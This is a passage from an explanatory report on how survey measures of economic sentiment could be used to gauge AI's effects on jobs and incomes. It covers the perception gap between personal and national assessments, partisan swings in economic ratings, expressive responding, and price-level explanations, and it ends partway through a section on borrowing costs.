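# Measuring AI's economic effects when public judgements of the economy differ from personal experience

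## What people say about their own finances and about the national economy

Americans tend to tell pollsters that their own finances are sound but that the national economy is poor. The gap between the two answers nearly doubled between 2019 and 2020 and has stayed wide since. Most of the evidence on this gap comes from the United States. Anyone measuring how artificial intelligence (AI) affects jobs and incomes has to account for it, because much of what governments know about how people experience economic change comes from asking them.

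*Lived conditions* are what has happened to a person's job, pay and opportunities and to the prices they face, whatever that person says about it. A *personal assessment* is what someone says about their own job, income or finances. A *national assessment* is what someone says about the economy or jobs in the country as a whole. If an employer cuts a bookkeeper's hours, her lived conditions have changed. She may still tell an interviewer that she is doing okay (her personal assessment) and that the economy is in terrible shape (her national assessment). The *perception gap* is the difference between personal and national assessments in the same population.

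### How researchers measure each one

Payroll records, tax returns and price collection are the usual evidence on lived conditions, but pollsters can also measure these conditions by asking about events rather than feelings. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, does this every autumn in its Survey of Household Economics and Decisionmaking (SHED), which in 2025 also covered AI at work. In the latest survey, conducted from 17 to 28 October 2025, 16% of adults had not paid all their bills in the previous month, and 26% had gone without some medical care in the past year because of the cost (Federal Reserve, *Economic Well-Being of U.S. Households in 2025*, 2026). Horowitz (2026), in *Many Americans Are Struggling to Afford Basic Necessities*, reported that 44% had trouble paying for a basic necessity in the past year, though "trouble" depends more on the respondent's judgement than an unpaid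 bill does.

The Federal Reserve asks people how they are managing financially and offers four answers: living comfortably, doing okay, just getting by, or finding it difficult to get by. It also asks them to rate both the national economy and their local economy as excellent, good, only fair or poor.

The Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, uses the same four words for economic conditions in the country. In July 2026, 24% of adults said excellent or good, 41% only fair and 35% poor, according to its *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (2026). Ratings were lower in an October poll by another organisation. YouGov's *Nearly half of Americans describe the economy as poor* (2026) reports that 20% said excellent or good and 49% poor.

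The two figures reported in the news each month are indexes, which combine the answers to several questions into one number. They cover different things, although journalists have traditionally called either one "consumer confidence". The University of Michigan builds its Index of Consumer Sentiment from five questions, whose wording is in Stanford University's *Index of Consumer Sentiment*. Two are about the household: whether the family is better or worse off financially than a year ago, and whether it expects to be better or worse off a year from now. Two are about the country, one covering the next twelve months and the other the next five years. The last is whether now is a good time to buy big household items such as a refrigerator, and the answer depends as much on prices and interest rates as on the buyer's own finances.

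The Michigan index combines personal and national assessments, so the total can hide which components changed. The University of Michigan Surveys of Consumers' *Preliminary Results for October 2026* (2026) put the index at 46.3, slightly below September's 48.1. People's expectations for their own finances and for business had both risen slightly, while their view of buying conditions had worsened sharply. By December the index had recovered to 55.7, according to the preliminary figure in Econbrowser's *Preliminary UMich Sentiment Upside Surprise* (2026).

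The Consumer Confidence Index, produced by the Conference Board, a business research group, focuses much more on the national economy. Four of its five questions are about business conditions and employment, now and six months ahead, and the fifth is about expected family income. The Conference Board's *Consumer Confidence Survey Technical Note* (2011) explains the calculation. For each question, analysts divide the share of positive answers by the sum of positive and negative ones, leaving out neutral answers, then scale the result so that the 1985 average equals 100. The index is the mean of the five results. In November 2010, 9.3% of respondents called business conditions good, 45.6% called them bad and 45.1% called them normal, so the ratio before scaling was 9.3 / (9.3 + 45.6), or about 0.17. The Conference Board kept its questions when it moved to an online sample, as it announced in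 its *Update to Consumer Confidence Survey* (2021).

This index jumped from 91.9 to 103.3 in November 2026, two months after its lowest reading since April 2014, according to ABC News' *US consumer confidence soars as election uncertainty ends, gas prices fall* (2026). The 103.3 can't be meaningfully compared with Michigan's 55.7 because the two indexes use different baselines and questions.

Economists watch both indexes mainly because they used to help forecast consumer spending, though they help much less now. The Chicago Fed's *Reassessing the Relationship Between Consumer Sentiment and Spending* (2026) correlated each index with annual growth in inflation-adjusted consumer spending over rolling ten-year windows. Before 2020, the correlation averaged 0.69 for Michigan and 0.60 for the Conference Board. It has since dropped to roughly zero for Michigan and 0.35 for the Conference Board.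 The Michigan survey itself may explain part of the drop. Axios' *Personal finance-economy sentiment gap widens* suggests more simply that people kept spending because they felt all right about their own finances, even if they were gloomy about everyone else's. Testing that idea requires separate answers about the household and the country, so neither index is much use for it.

### The gap in the Federal Reserve's survey

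The Federal Reserve's *Economic Well-Being of U.S. Households (SHED)* has those separate answers, from the same people, for nine consecutive years. The figures below come from it, and the last column is the first minus the third.

| Year | Own finances: at least doing okay (%) | Local economy: good or excellent (%) | National economy: good or excellent (%) | Perception gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
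| 2017 | 74 | 57 | 41 | 33 |
| 2018 | 75 | 64 | 51 | 24 |
| 2019 | 75 | 63 | 50 | 25 |
| 2020 | 75 | 43 | 26 | 49 |
| 2021 | 78 | 48 | 24 | 54 |
| 2022 | 73 | 38 | 18 | 55 |
| 2023 | 72 | 42 | 22 | 50 |
| 2024 | 73 | 46 | 29 | 44 |
| 2025 | 73 | 45 | 26 | 47 |

In 2019, 75% of adults said they were at least doing okay financially, and 50% rated the national economy good or excellent. In October 2025, the figures were 73% and 26%. The gap between the two measures grew from 25 points to 47 because ratings of the national economy fell by 24 points, while personal assessments fell by only 2.

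The ratings fell in 2020 because the pandemic shut down much of the economy, but their failure to recover still needs explaining. Starting the comparison in 2019 also makes the growth in the gap look somewhat larger, since the gap was already 33 points in 2017. It has grown by 14 points since 2017, compared with 22 points since 2019.

The size of the 47-point gap between people's views of their own finances and of the national economy deserves little weight, because "doing okay" is a lower bar than "good". The 73% who rated their own finances favourably in 2025 included 39% who were doing okay and 34% who were living comfortably. If only those living comfortably are counted, the gap shrinks to 8 points. The data give no reason to prefer either cut-off.

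SSRS's *Economic Attitudes Survey Wave 5* gives some idea of how much the wording matters. The polling firm asks people to rate the US economy and their own finances on the same five-point scale, from very good to very bad. In mid-October 2025, as the Federal Reserve was starting fieldwork for SHED, 42% rated their finances good or very good and 21% said the same of the economy. The gap remains on a common scale, but at 21 points it is less than half of SHED's. At the other end, 28% rated their finances bad or very bad and 53% said the same of the economy.

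The change in the gap over time is more reliable than its size in any one year. If the easier wording of the question about people's own finances adds the same number of points to the gap every year, subtracting the 2019 gap from the 2025 gap removes that effect. The wording would then not explain any of the 22-point increase.

That argument depends on *b* being fixed, and it may not be. If most people are well above the line between "doing okay" and "just getting by", their circumstances can worsen a fair amount before many of them cross it. Some evidence suggests this has happened. In the Federal Reserve's 2025 survey, 28% of people said they were worse off than a year earlier and only 23% said they were better off. The worse-off share is still above its pre-pandemic levels, so people have felt less positive about their own finances than a steady 73% suggests. But answers to the question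 about getting by can also change substantially: the favourable share rose from 62% in 2013 to 75% in 2018. If household finances had declined nearly as steeply as national ratings, that share probably would not have stayed almost flat.

If 73% of adults are at least doing okay financially and only 26% think the national economy is good, then at least 47% must be doing okay without thinking the national economy is good. The corresponding minimum in 2019 was 25%.

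Those people could still be right. In 2025, 91% of adults with family incomes of $100,000 or more were at least doing okay, but only 45% of those with less than $25,000 were. A comfortable person who knows how poorer people are doing can reasonably call the economy "only fair", because the national question also covers other people's troubles, and perhaps the future. The timing is harder to explain this way, because the share of Americans who say they are in financial difficulty has hardly changed since 2019, while the national rating has halved.

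Ratings of the local economy offer a useful middle ground between people's views of their own finances and of the national economy. People see at least part of the local economy for themselves, and they rate it with the same words as the national economy, so the two ratings can be compared directly. Local ratings have been higher every year, by 13 points in 2019 and 19 in 2025. That gap widened much less than the gap between personal finances and the national economy, which grew from 25 points to 47. Most of the decline in national ratings therefore also appears in local ratings. This is evidence against the idea that Americans are content with everything they can see and gloomy only about what they hear. It does not rule the idea out, since people who have absorbed a grim picture of the country may well let it affect how they rate their local economy.

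Local ratings seem to reflect real local conditions. Between 2024 and 2025, they fell by 3 points in metropolitan areas and rose by 6 elsewhere. The Federal Reserve suggests that prices may be part of the reason, because the share of people who said higher prices had left them worse off dropped sharply outside metropolitan areas but barely changed within them.

### The "vibecession", and two ways of voting on the economy

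In a June 2022 newsletter, the economic commentator Kyla Scanlon coined the term "vibecession" for a period when statistics show growth or stability but people feel as if they are in a recession. The term caught on. The perception gap in SHED was widest that autumn.

Scanlon's term "vibecession" contrasts public feeling with official statistics, while the perception gap compares people's survey answers about their own finances with their answers about the national economy. The gap can be wide even when the statistics are bad. It was 49 points in late 2020, some months after the pandemic recession had ended, when unemployment was still well above its level of a year earlier and a low opinion of the national economy was easy to defend.

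Political scientists had been interested in the difference between people's views of their own finances and of the national economy long before, because it bears on how people vote. In *Sociotropic Politics*, Donald Kinder and Roderick Kiewiet (1981) contrasted two kinds of economic voter. *Pocketbook voters* judge the government by their own finances, so a worker who has lost her job turns against it and one who has had a raise supports it. *Sociotropic voters* judge it by how the national economy seems to be doing, so the worker who has lost her job may still support the government if she thinks the country is prospering. Using American election surveys, Kinder and Kiewiet found that people's assessments of the national economy predicted their votes better than personal hardship, which had surprisingly little to do with how they voted.

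"Sociotropic" describes which information people use, though readers often take it to mean unselfish. Kinder and Kiewiet were careful to separate information from motives. A perfectly selfish voter might look at the national economy because it is better evidence of the government's competence than her own luck at work, and a competent government is good for her in the long run.

If people vote on their view of the national economy more than on their own finances, AI's economic effects will reach politics mostly through that view. In any one year, the people who lose a job or get a raise because of AI are likely to be far fewer than those who have only heard about such changes, and many of those affected will never learn that AI was the cause. Views of the national economy also shift with the party in power, which makes them hard to use as a measure of AI's effects.

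The SSRS polls show the difficulty, because they ask people about both their own employment situation and the US job market. In October 2025, 48% of adults rated their own situation good or very good, and 26% said the same of the job market. By February 2026 the first figure was 45%, a change within the margin of error, while the second had fallen to 12%. The share calling the job market "very bad" had doubled, from 13% to 28%. This fall deserves some caution, because it appears in a single poll and the share of people worried about the job market rose only from 67% to 70% over the same months. Whether AI played any part can't be determined from the answers. An official who wanted to know that winter whether AI was hurting workers could have found almost no change or a steep decline, depending on which question they looked at, and Kinder and Kiewiet's evidence suggests that views of the national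 job market are the ones that matter in elections.

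## How party loyalty moves judgements of the national economy

In September 2024, two months before Donald Trump won back the presidency, 10% of Republicans and 41% of Democrats rated the US economy excellent or good. A year later, 44% of Republicans and 10% of Democrats did. The share among all adults went from 25% to 26%. These figures come from Pew Research Center, which counts independents who lean towards a party as supporters of that party.

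The *partisan gap* is the difference between how supporters of different parties answer the same question. Democrats were 31 points more positive than Republicans in 2024, but Republicans were 34 points more positive in 2025. If the two groups are about equal in size, about four in five of the people who rated the economy well in 2024 were Democrats, and about four in five in 2025 were Republicans. The total barely changed, so an official watching only that figure would have missed the reversal.

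People's reasons for rating the economy well also changed. In January 2024, 43% of those who rated it well cited low unemployment, but by September 2025 only 5% did, according to Pew Research Center's *Most Americans continue to rate the U.S. economy negatively* (2025). Unemployment had risen somewhat in between, but the more likely explanation is that different people were now giving the good ratings, and for other reasons.

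Worry about jobs also shifted along party lines, which matters more for measuring AI's effects on work. Between September 2024 and September 2025, the share of Republicans "very concerned" about people who want to work being unable to find jobs fell from 42% to 26%. Among Democrats it rose from 38% to 57%. The overall share went from 40% to 42%.

The University of Michigan's sentiment index has the same pattern. In June 2022, with Joe Biden in office and inflation near its peak, Democrats scored 66.4 and Republicans 33. In April 2026, with Donald Trump in office, Democrats scored 31.8 and Republicans 87.1 (Axios (2026), *Americans hate the 2026 economy*). Joanne Hsu, who directs the Michigan survey, traces the pattern back at least to Ronald Reagan's presidency. Supporters of the president's party are more positive about the economy, so the two parties switch places when the presidency changes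 parties, while independents stay in the middle (Hsu (2026), *Sentiment, Web-Based Data Collection, and Partisanship*).

### Splitting a change into shared and partisan parts

Some simple arithmetic helps to separate changes that both parties report from changes that depend on party. Write ΔR for the change in the Republican figure, in percentage points, and ΔD for the change in the Democratic one. Then:

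- Shared change = (ΔR + ΔD) / 2
- Partisan change = (ΔR − ΔD) / 2

The shared change is the average of the Republican change (ΔR) and the Democratic change (ΔD), and the partisan change is half the difference, (ΔR − ΔD)/2. A positive partisan change means Republicans became more positive about the economy relative to Democrats. From September 2024 to September 2025, ΔR was +34 points and ΔD was −31, so the shared change was +1.5 and the partisan change was +32.5.

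The table applies the split to five periods in the Pew Research Center series.

| Period | Republicans (%) | Democrats (%) | Shared change | Partisan change | Change in the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to April 2020 | 81 to 37 | 39 to 11 | −36 | −8 | −34 |
| November 2020 to March 2021 | 56 to 25 | 19 to 21 | −14.5 | −16.5 | −13 |
| January to July 2022 | 20 to 5 | 36 to 20 | −15.5 | +0.5 | −15 |
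| September 2024 to September 2025 | 10 to 44 | 41 to 10 | +1.5 | +32.5 | +1 |
| January to July 2026 | 49 to 41 | 10 to 10 | −4 | −4 | −4 |

The shared change stays close to the change in the total, as expected when the two parties' supporters are similar in number. The first half of 2022 is the clearest example of a shared change. Inflation was climbing to its highest rate in decades, and ratings fell by 15 points among Republicans and 16 among Democrats, even though a Democrat was president. In the year to September 2025, by contrast, the partisan change was very large and there was almost no shared change.

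The last row shows the method's main weakness. Between January and July 2026, Republicans' ratings fell by 8 points and Democrats' ratings did not change, yet the formula gives a "shared" fall of 4 points. The shared change is only an average, so it would be the same if each party's ratings had fallen by 4 points. The partisan change of −4 shows that the parties reacted differently, because it would be zero if they had reacted alike.

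The share of Democrats who rated the economy positively did not change, but it started at only 10%, so it had little room to fall. Many Democrats could have moved from "only fair" to "poor" without affecting it. Conditions may therefore have worsened for both parties in 2026, even though the share giving positive ratings fell only among Republicans.

A related problem is that party loyalty may not affect both parties' ratings equally. Between November 2020 and March 2021, as Biden replaced Trump, Republican ratings fell by 31 points and Democratic ratings rose by 2. The formula gives a shared fall of 14.5 points, while unemployment was edging down. It seems more likely that Republicans reacted at once to losing the White House and that Democrats, in the middle of a pandemic winter, didn't yet feel much better about the economy.

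Which party appears more responsive also depends on whether the change is measured in points or as a proportion of the starting figure. In early 2020 the Republican figure fell more in points (44, compared with 28 for Democrats), but the Democratic figure fell more proportionally (by nearly three quarters, compared with a little over half for Republicans).

People also change parties, which can change a party's average rating of the economy even if nobody's opinion of it changes. The Michigan survey interviews some respondents again after six and twelve months, and Hsu reports that in recent years roughly one in five has named a different affiliation the second time. Suppose that 49 of 100 Republicans rate the economy well, and that ten of the other 51 stop calling themselves Republicans. The share of Republicans who rate the economy well then rises from 49% to 54% (49 out of 90). The share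 of Republicans in the Michigan sample has fallen below its historical range since March 2025. If the people who left were the ones disappointed with the economy, Republicans' ratings of it fell more in 2026 than the figures show.

Hsu finds that estimates based on independents alone match the national ones, which suggests that the national trend reflects more than partisan disagreement. Independents aren't neutral, though, since in web interviews their mood leans slightly towards that of whichever party is out of power. Marketplace's *The widening gap between political affiliation and consumer sentiment* (2025) reports that some economists now find consumers' moods harder to measure because partisanship is so persistent.

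A partisan change is not necessarily a mistake, because supporters of different parties live in different places, work in different industries and care about different things. The Pew Research Center poll of April 2025 took place shortly after Trump announced sweeping tariffs and stock markets became volatile. A Democrat who rated the economy lower that month might have been expressing disapproval of the president or might have believed that tariffs do damage, and both would be counted as partisan change.

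### The swing after the 2026 midterms

After Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026, the two parties' views of the economy moved in opposite directions, even though Trump remained president. The parties usually swap views when the White House changes party.

Morning Consult, a polling company, surveyed about 5,000 adults around the midterms on five measures of confidence. Republicans' view of business conditions over the next five years fell by 12 points, while Democrats' rose by 9, according to International Business Times' *Republicans Are More Pessimistic About The Economic Future After The Midterms* (2026). That is a shared change of −1.5 points and a partisan change of −10.5 points. A 12 November Axios report, quoted in Political Wire's *How the Midterms Swing Each Party's Economic Feelings* (2026), called the shift unusually sharp for a midterm. Big swings normally follow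 presidential elections. For example, between October and December 2024, Michigan's index fell from 91.4 to 70.9 among Democrats and rose from 53.6 to 81.6 among Republicans, according to Axios' *Democrats are gloomy about the economy, and Republicans are optimistic* (2024).

In the Morning Consult data, Democrats' expectations for their personal finances over the next year rose by 12 points and Republicans' fell by 6. Party loyalty evidently affects personal expectations as well as national assessments, so researchers can't rely on personal expectations to avoid partisan bias. Reports of current finances may be more reliable. In the Michigan survey for early December, people's expectations improved while their view of their current finances edged down. Hsu, quoted in Reuters' *US consumer sentiment improves further in early December* (2026), linked the decline to dissatisfaction with the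 cost of living.

The 11.4-point jump in the Conference Board's index in November is harder to interpret because several things happened at once. Rugaber (2026) reported in *US consumer confidence soars with elections in the rearview mirror* that confidence rose sharply among Democrats and independents and declined modestly among Republicans. But the average price of petrol had also dropped from $4.30 to $3.61 a gallon in a month, and the unemployment rate had fallen slightly to 4.1%.

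Economists emphasize different causes of the November jump in consumer confidence. In Econbrowser's *November Confidence Boost Interpreted* (2026), Menzie Chinn attributes it to the expectations of Democrats and independents, presumably in response to the elections. Fergus McCormick of the Conference Board pointed to lower uncertainty after the elections and stronger perceptions of the job market. The index's present-conditions component rose by 13.7 points, more than the index as a whole, according to Morningstar's *U.S. Consumer Confidence Came Roaring Back in November, Conference Board Says* (2026). So hope about what a new Congress would do can't explain the whole jump.

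Cheaper petrol should have raised Republicans' confidence too. Their modest decline is what one would expect if good news raised everyone's reported confidence while the election result lowered Republicans' and raised Democrats' further. This explanation is more plausible because independents, who had less of a stake in the result, also grew more confident. The published figures can't show how much each influence contributed.

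Econbrowser noted that Michigan's November data showed a similar but much weaker divergence between the parties. This may be partly because some of the November interviews took place before the vote. December's preliminary reading is the first based entirely on interviews after the vote. According to Econbrowser, it shows Republicans' expectations moving in the opposite direction to those of Democrats and independents, though one preliminary month is weak evidence. The Harvard CAPS/Harris Poll (2026) of 2,150 registered voters shows a similar pattern on the broader question of whether the country is on the right track. From October to November, the share of Democrats who thought it was rose from 13% to 21%, while the share of Republicans slipped from 59% to 56%, a drop small enough to be chance.

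A change in expectations after an election can also be sensible. *In Wake of Democrats' Midterm Victory, Majority of Americans Approve* (Shepard, Daniller and Van Green, 2026) reports that eight in ten Americans now think Trump will not get his programmes passed over the next few years. A Democrat who thinks those programmes harm the economy has a reason to expect better times if Congress blocks them, and a Republican who thinks they help has a reason to expect worse. Sincere belief can therefore produce a partisan swing too, and only other kinds of evidence can show how much of the swing is sincere.

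### Whether people believe what they tell pollsters

*Expressive responding* means giving a survey answer to show party loyalty rather than to report what one believes. A Republican who privately thinks the economy is middling may call it "good" because they take the question as a chance to support a Republican president. If expressive responding explains most of the partisan gap, Republicans and Democrats disagree about the economy much less than their answers suggest.

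Party loyalty affects how people answer survey questions about the national economy, though political scientists long took those answers more or less at face value. The classic demonstration is Larry Bartels' *Beyond the Running Tally* (2002), which used data from the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. The 1988 survey included a question on whether inflation had got better or worse since 1980. The rate had fallen from 13.5% to 4.1%, yet more than half of strong Democrats said that inflation had got worse under Reagan, and only 8% said it had got much better. Strong Republicans mostly said it had improved.

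Bartels also used repeated interviews with the same people between 1990 and 1992 to show that party loyalty shaped how their perceptions changed. He was challenging the theory that party loyalty is a "running tally" of how well each party has governed in a person's experience, which implies that people who see the same events should gradually come to agree. Other scholars had argued that when the opinions of both parties' supporters rise and fall together, both groups must be learning from events without much bias. Bartels replied that parallel movement is a sign of bias, because unbiased people with the same information should move closer together. This holds only if both sides agree on what the information means, and people who disagree about, say, tariffs may not. But his argument does explain why parallel movement alone can't show whether people are biased.

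The 1988 answers and the later interviews don't show whether those Democrats really believed that inflation had risen. Two papers published in the same journal in 2015 addressed this question by paying people for correct answers. The payment gives people who know the correct answer a reason to give it instead of their party's answer, but people who sincerely believe the party's answer will still give it.

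In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015), John Bullock, Alan Gerber, Seth Hill and Gregory Huber ran two experiments using factual questions that Democrats and Republicans tend to answer differently. In the first, each correct answer improved a respondent's chance of winning a $200 gift certificate, and the gap between the two parties' answers was about 55% smaller than among people with no incentive. In the second, small payments for correct answers shrank the gap by about 60%. Also paying a smaller amount for "don't know" brought the reduction to about 80%.

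Paying for "don't know" changes the answers of some people who would still give partisan answers if only correct answers were paid. Suppose a correct answer earns 10 cents and "don't know" earns 3. Someone who thinks their best guess has less than a 30% chance of being right earns more on average by admitting ignorance. If "don't know" earned nothing, the same person would guess, and might as well guess in their party's favour. Adding the payment for "don't know" increased the reduction in the partisan gap from 60% to 80%, which suggests that many partisan answers come from people who have no firm belief on the subject.

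During George W. Bush's presidency, Markus Prior, Gaurav Sood and Kabir Khanna asked nationally representative samples factual questions about economic conditions, and offered some respondents a dollar or two for each correct answer. The offer reduced partisan differences by roughly half (*You Cannot Be Serious*, 2015). The researchers interpret this to mean that many people treat a factual question about the economy as a question of opinion unless something prompts them to take it literally.

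If the same proportions applied to the 34-point gap of September 2025, between 7 and 17 points of it would remain. This is only a rough illustration, and there are good reasons to distrust it. Researchers can pay people for correct answers about inflation and unemployment, which have official figures, but not for rating the economy "excellent" or "only fair", because neither rating is correct. Payment may also encourage respondents to give the answer they think the researchers want, even if they don't believe it. And these experiments took place more than a decade ago, when the parties were less hostile to each other.

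### Whether spending follows partisan optimism

Another approach is to look at what people buy instead of what they say. If Republicans really become more optimistic when a Republican wins, and Democrats more pessimistic, their spending should diverge a little.

In *Partisanship and Economic Behavior* (2009), Gerber and Huber tested whether partisan opinions of the economy affect spending. They had no record of what individual Republicans and Democrats bought, so they compared quarterly taxable sales in counties that leaned towards the winner of a presidential election with sales in counties that leaned towards the loser. Sales after the election varied with a county's politics, in the direction one would expect if the winner's supporters were more optimistic about the economy. Gerber and Huber concluded that people act on the opinions they give to pollsters.

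That conclusion has not held up well. Mary McGrath reanalysed the data in *Economic Behavior and the Partisan Perceptual Screen* (2017) and found that the relationship disappeared when she removed a single state in a single year, Texas in 1996. She also found no effect in data from the next two presidential elections. Atif Mian, Amir Sufi and Nasim Khoshkhou reached a similar result in *Partisan Bias, Economic Expectations, and Household Spending* (2023). They showed that party loyalty has come to affect people's economic expectations much more strongly over the past two decades, with large shifts after the 2008 and 2016 elections, but they found no matching shift in records of household spending.

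The lack of an effect on spending fits expressive responding but doesn't prove it, partly because researchers generally compare places, and no place is all of one party. Suppose that after an election the winner's supporters spend 2% more than the loser's. If 60% of people in one county and 40% in another back the winner, average spending in the two counties would differ by only 0.2 × 2%, or 0.4%. Ordinary changes in local employment or house prices could easily hide a difference that small.

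A person might also sincerely expect the country to prosper but not expect any extra income, and so have no reason to buy a car. This explanation is weaker than it once seemed, because partisans in Morning Consult's 2026 figures also changed their expectations for their own finances. Those expectations are either partly expressions of party loyalty too, or sincere but too vague to act on.

Some people do invest according to their partisan beliefs. *Belief Disagreement and Portfolio Choice* (2022), by Maarten Meeuwis, Jonathan Parker, Antoinette Schoar and Duncan Simester, examines the investments of millions of American households. After the 2016 election, likely Republicans moved towards shares and likely Democrats towards safer assets. A small group of investors who made large changes accounted for most of the difference, which may be why nothing similar appears in everyday spending.

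*The Effect of Consumer Sentiment on Consumption* (Christian Gillitzer and Nalini Prasad, 2018) found that partisan optimism did affect consumption in Australia. After changes of federal government, supporters of the winning side became more optimistic about the economy, and vehicle purchases followed that optimism. The American results therefore shouldn't be assumed to hold elsewhere, and it isn't clear why the two countries differ.

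Expressive responding probably accounts for a large part of the American partisan gap, perhaps half or more on questions of fact. The rest seems to be a mixture of sincere belief and loosely held impressions that people fill in with whatever their own side is saying. In *Partisan Elites as Culprits?* (2018), Martin Bisgaard and Rune Slothuus found an example of the latter in Denmark. They followed a panel of voters through a period in 2010 when the governing centre-right party, after playing down the budget deficit, began to present it as a serious problem. The party's supporters, whose loyalty had not changed, then became more worried about the deficit.

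### How far real conditions still get through

Republicans' ratings of the economy fell in 2026 even though their party held the White House. Loyalty gave them a reason to keep their ratings high, so the fall is unlikely to be partisan cheerleading. Between January and July, the share of Republicans rating the economy excellent or good fell from 49% to 41%, as the table above shows. The share who thought Trump's policies had made the economy worse rose from 18% to 28%, according to Pew Research Center. In the Michigan survey, Republican sentiment fell from 97.1 in February to 82 in August, its lowest level in either of Trump's terms except for December 2020, while Democratic sentiment fell only from 41.8 to 40.2 (Zapler (2026), in *Republicans sour on the economy*).

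Petrol prices had risen sharply after the United States went to war with Iran in February, and inflation had not slowed. Hsu told Zapler that Republicans had expected very good results from the administration's policies, including tariffs, and hadn't seen them. So the fall may reflect disappointment as well as worse conditions. In either case, Republicans were responding to events, even though this went against their party's interest.

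Republicans' expectations for the economy began falling long before their ratings of current conditions did. In Pew Research Center data, the share who thought the economy would be better a year later fell from 73% in February 2025 to 65% in April, 55% in September and 41% by July 2026. Over the first eight months of that decline, the share who called current conditions excellent or good rose from 18% to 44%. Loyal Republicans in 2025 could apparently praise the current economy while growing less sure about the next year. Researchers looking for early signs of trouble among the president's supporters may therefore learn more from those supporters' expectations than from their ratings of the present, even though elections also shift expectations.

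Hsu also said that Republicans and Democrats "move broadly in parallel" the vast majority of the time. In September 2026, for example, sentiment fell considerably in both parties as petrol prices and trade tensions rose again, according to Xinhua's *U.S. consumer sentiment takes a hit in September* (2026). The University of Michigan Surveys of Consumers reported that by October consumers across the political spectrum thought the economy's direction had weakened since the start of the year.

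In *Bias Will Find a Way* (2015), Bisgaard used British surveys from 2004 to 2010, when Labour was in government before and during the financial crisis. As the recession deepened, Labour's supporters joined its opponents in acknowledging that the economy had got worse, and the two sides' ratings converged. They disagreed instead about whether the government was responsible. It seems that even loyal voters find a large enough shock hard to deny, though they can still choose whom to blame.

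AI's effects on jobs may be very different from such a shock. They could arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single event that everyone recognises, and party loyalty can influence people's answers most under those conditions. In the twelve months to September 2025, the partisan change in concern about finding work was 17.5 points, while the shared change was only 1.5 points. A partisan change that large could easily have hidden a modest real effect of AI on hiring.

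Party loyalty does much less to explain why Americans as a whole have rated the national economy so poorly since 2020. In September 2019, under President Trump, 75% of Republicans and 41% of Democrats rated the economy excellent or good. In September 2025, again under Trump, the figures were 44% and 10%. Both had fallen by 31 points, so the gap between the parties was unchanged.

The two parties' ratings fell by exactly the same amount partly by chance, since each party's figure has a margin of error of a few points, and equal falls can have different causes. Democrats rated the economy about as well under Trump in 2019 as under Biden in 2024, so their dislike of a Republican president evidently had little effect on their ratings in 2019. It may have more effect now, in which case partisanship explains some of their 31-point fall. The Republican fall is harder to attribute to partisanship,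 because party loyalty should have kept Republican ratings up in both 2019 and 2025, yet they were 31 points lower in 2025.

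## Prices, news and survey methods as other causes of the gap

The share of Americans who told Pew Research Center that the economy was excellent or good fell from 57% in January 2020 to 24% in July 2026. Most of the fall came in the first months of the pandemic, and the puzzle is why ratings never recovered. Party loyalty mainly changes which party's supporters rate the economy higher, so it can't account for a lasting drop in the total.

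Economists usually approach the puzzle by estimating how the University of Michigan's sentiment index moved with unemployment, inflation and share prices before 2020, then using that relationship to predict the index in the years since. From about 2021, the actual index is well below the predicted one. The *shortfall* is the difference between the two.

The Michigan index mixes personal and national assessments, so a factor that explains the shortfall may not explain the perception gap. The size of the shortfall also depends on the modeller's choices. In *It's the prices, stupid*, the data journalist G. Elliott Morris (2026) measured inflation with the consumer price index, and his model's predictions of the Michigan index after 2020 were off by an average of 20 points. Using the Federal Reserve's preferred measure, which leaves out food and energy, roughly halved the error.

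### The level of prices

Inflation can return to normal while prices stay high. Suppose a week's groceries cost $100 and shoppers are used to increases of 2% a year, so they expect to pay about $104 two years later. If prices rise by 8% in the first year and 2% in the second, the bill comes to about $110. Inflation is back at 2%, but the bill is about 6% higher than shoppers expected, and it will stay that far above the level implied by steady 2% increases until prices grow more slowly than 2% a year.

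Jared Bernstein, who chaired President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers, and Daniel Posthumus tested this idea in SIEPR's *The way we were* (2026), a brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. They extended the price trend of 2014–19 to the present and compared actual prices with it:

Price spike = ln(actual price level) − ln(trend price level)

In the grocery example, the spike is 0.057, or roughly 6%. When Bernstein and Posthumus added this term to their model, the shortfall disappeared, and sentiment in 2024 and 2025 was a little better than predicted. Morris got a similar result with his own version, which reduced his average error to 5.8 points.

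Morris did slightly better still, with an error of 4.7 points, by using the share of people who tell the Michigan survey that higher prices have hurt their household finances. That result deserves less weight than he gives it, because he is partly predicting the index from itself. People give this answer when explaining why they are worse off than a year ago, and whether they are worse off is one of the five questions in the index.

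The economist Krugman, in *Lies, Damned Lies and Economic Vibes*, accepts that prices matter but doubts that they explain everything. Many things changed after 2020, so any variable that was near zero before then and large afterwards would fit the data, whatever the real cause. Krugman also asks why the anger has not worn off, since few people remember what groceries cost in April 2021. He adds that prices rose by almost the same amount in Ronald Reagan's first term as under Biden, and inflation fell in both cases, yet Reagan won re-election on the strength of the economy.

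The Reagan comparison counts against the theory, as do SIEPR's own results. A model without the price spike predicted sentiment well for the inflation of 1979–80, and adding the spike made its predictions slightly worse. Bernstein and Posthumus suspect that people in the 1970s were used to inflation, whereas the shock of 2021–22 followed decades of low inflation.

Morris (2026), in *Here's a model of consumer sentiment that doesn't suck*, built this idea into his measure by dividing excess prices by average inflation over the previous ten years. The adjusted measure cut the typical error after 2020 from 21.4 points to 8.7, but for the 1970s and early 1980s it cut the error only from 9.7 to 9.6. So the adjustment stops the theory from failing in the earlier period, but it provides no evidence that the price level mattered then.

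People have had new reasons to complain about prices, which at least partly answers Krugman's question about fading memories. In February 2026, 46% of consumers mentioned unprompted that high prices had eroded their living standards. By November, after a spring and summer of expensive petrol, the share had risen to 57% (Ehsan, 2026, *Consumers Are Now Worried About an AI Bubble, Michigan Survey Says*).

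The price level explains the perception gap less well. Everyone pays higher prices, so people's ratings of their own finances should have fallen too, but in the Federal Reserve's survey they barely did. Perhaps people whose pay has kept up credit themselves for the raise and blame the economy for the prices. That would produce the gap, but the sentiment models don't include a test of it.

### The cost of borrowing

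The US consumer price index leaves out interest costs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics removed mortgage rates from the index in 1983 and car-loan rates in 1998. In *The Cost of Money is Part of the Cost of Living* (2024), Bolhuis, Cramer and colleagues proposed that this omission explains much of the shortfall, because borrowing costs had risen faster than at any time in decades.

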